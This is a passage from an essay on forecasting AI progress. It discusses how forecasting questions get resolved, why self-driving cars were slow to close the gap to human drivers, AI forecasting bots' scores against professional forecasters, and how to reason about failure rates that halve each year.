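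Forecasters who have seen earlier claims collapse may overcorrect. Learning that a system was 10 points short rather than 4 is a good reason to expect the gap to close later, but it isn't evidence about how fast the system is improving. Someone who responds by distrusting all signs of improvement no longer overrates the system's current ability but now underestimates its rate of progress. Users who dwell on a familiar chatbot's remaining mistakes could also underestimate its rate of progress, even if they never overrated it.

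### When a question resolves too early

A forecasting question resolves when its organisers declare the answer. If they accept a developer's announcement as proof, they may resolve the question years before the gap closes.

The voice-actor milestone from Grace's survey shows how much the forecasters' apparent accuracy can depend on the evidence a judge accepts. A judge who relied on developers' statements could have declared the milestone met in December 2017, based on Google's claims for Tacotron 2. That would have been seven or eight years before the date the 2016 respondents gave, making them look far too cautious. A judge who accepted a blind test with ordinary listeners and short clips would have waited until 2025. A judge who insisted on expert listeners, as the wording requires, might still not consider the milestone met.

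Other parts of the wording are also open to argument. A lab might be able to do something within a year without ever doing it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a task is "feasible". Levermore therefore counted only what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, about a year after the date for which he scored the forecasts. He and Alexander agreed on nearly all the milestones, but Alexander counted the high-school history essay as achieved in 2023 and Levermore did not.

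A question that requires several different skills is harder to resolve based on one impressive result. Alexander describes a popular question about general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. To count, an AI must be able to build a Lego set, get through job interviews for programmers and answer questions in any field as well as an expert. It must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. Criteria like these protect against a single weak test, but the question could stay open for years after AI has gained every other skill because no robot can build the Lego set.

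Waiting for official confirmation can cause a similar delay. Todd expects that formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution could take several years. If the solution holds up, a forecasting question that resolves on the validation date would make forecasters who expected a late solution look more accurate than they were.

Organisers could avoid both problems by separating the date of the achievement from the date of the check. For a synthetic voice, they could specify the length of the clips, who the listeners are, whether a human recording plays alongside, and how small a difference counts as no difference. If a saved sample passes that test two years later, they would resolve the question to the date the system produced the sample. Nobody would have to trust the announcement, and a delay in testing wouldn't make the achievement look later than it was.

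### Whether the last flaws take longest

Self-driving cars are a well-known case of a gap that was slow to close. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, argues that some problems become apparent only gradually. A car that can't stay in its lane will never drive far enough to encounter windblown trash, and one that can't handle trash won't cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Each solution exposes another problem, so the goal seems to get further away.

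A 2007 race for driverless cars produced promising results. Sixteen years later, companies' cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but they were still not ready for general use. One had driven into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. People had also found that they could disable the cars by putting traffic cones on the hoods. The essay's author knows of nobody who foresaw this.

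Forecasting itself is a counterexample. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* how teams of AI forecasting bots have scored against professional forecasters on Metaculus. A score of zero would mean the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
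| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In mid-2025 the gap between the professionals and the bots seemed to be widening, but within a year it had almost disappeared. The professionals' small lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant, although four of the ten individually beat every bot. Anyone who had extended the mid-2025 trend would have concluded that the gap would never close. FrontierMath scores also rose without slowing near the end, from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

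One reason for the difference may be how reliable people are at the task. Suppose a system fails 40% of the time and halves its failures every year. If people fail 5% of the time, it will catch up in three years. If people fail only once in 1,000 attempts, it will need almost nine years, and for most of that time its failures will be rare. Driving resembles the second case because people seldom crash, whereas forecasting is closer to the first because even the best forecasters are often wrong.

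In this example the failure rate falls by 20 percentage points in the first year and by less than one point in the seventh, although the system improves by the same proportion each year. A forecaster who counts percentage points will expect the last stretch to go faster than it does. When a score is low and doubling, the same habit leads the forecaster to expect slower progress than actually occurs. In both cases, it is better to estimate how long the system takes to double its successes or halve its failures, and then to find out how often people fail.
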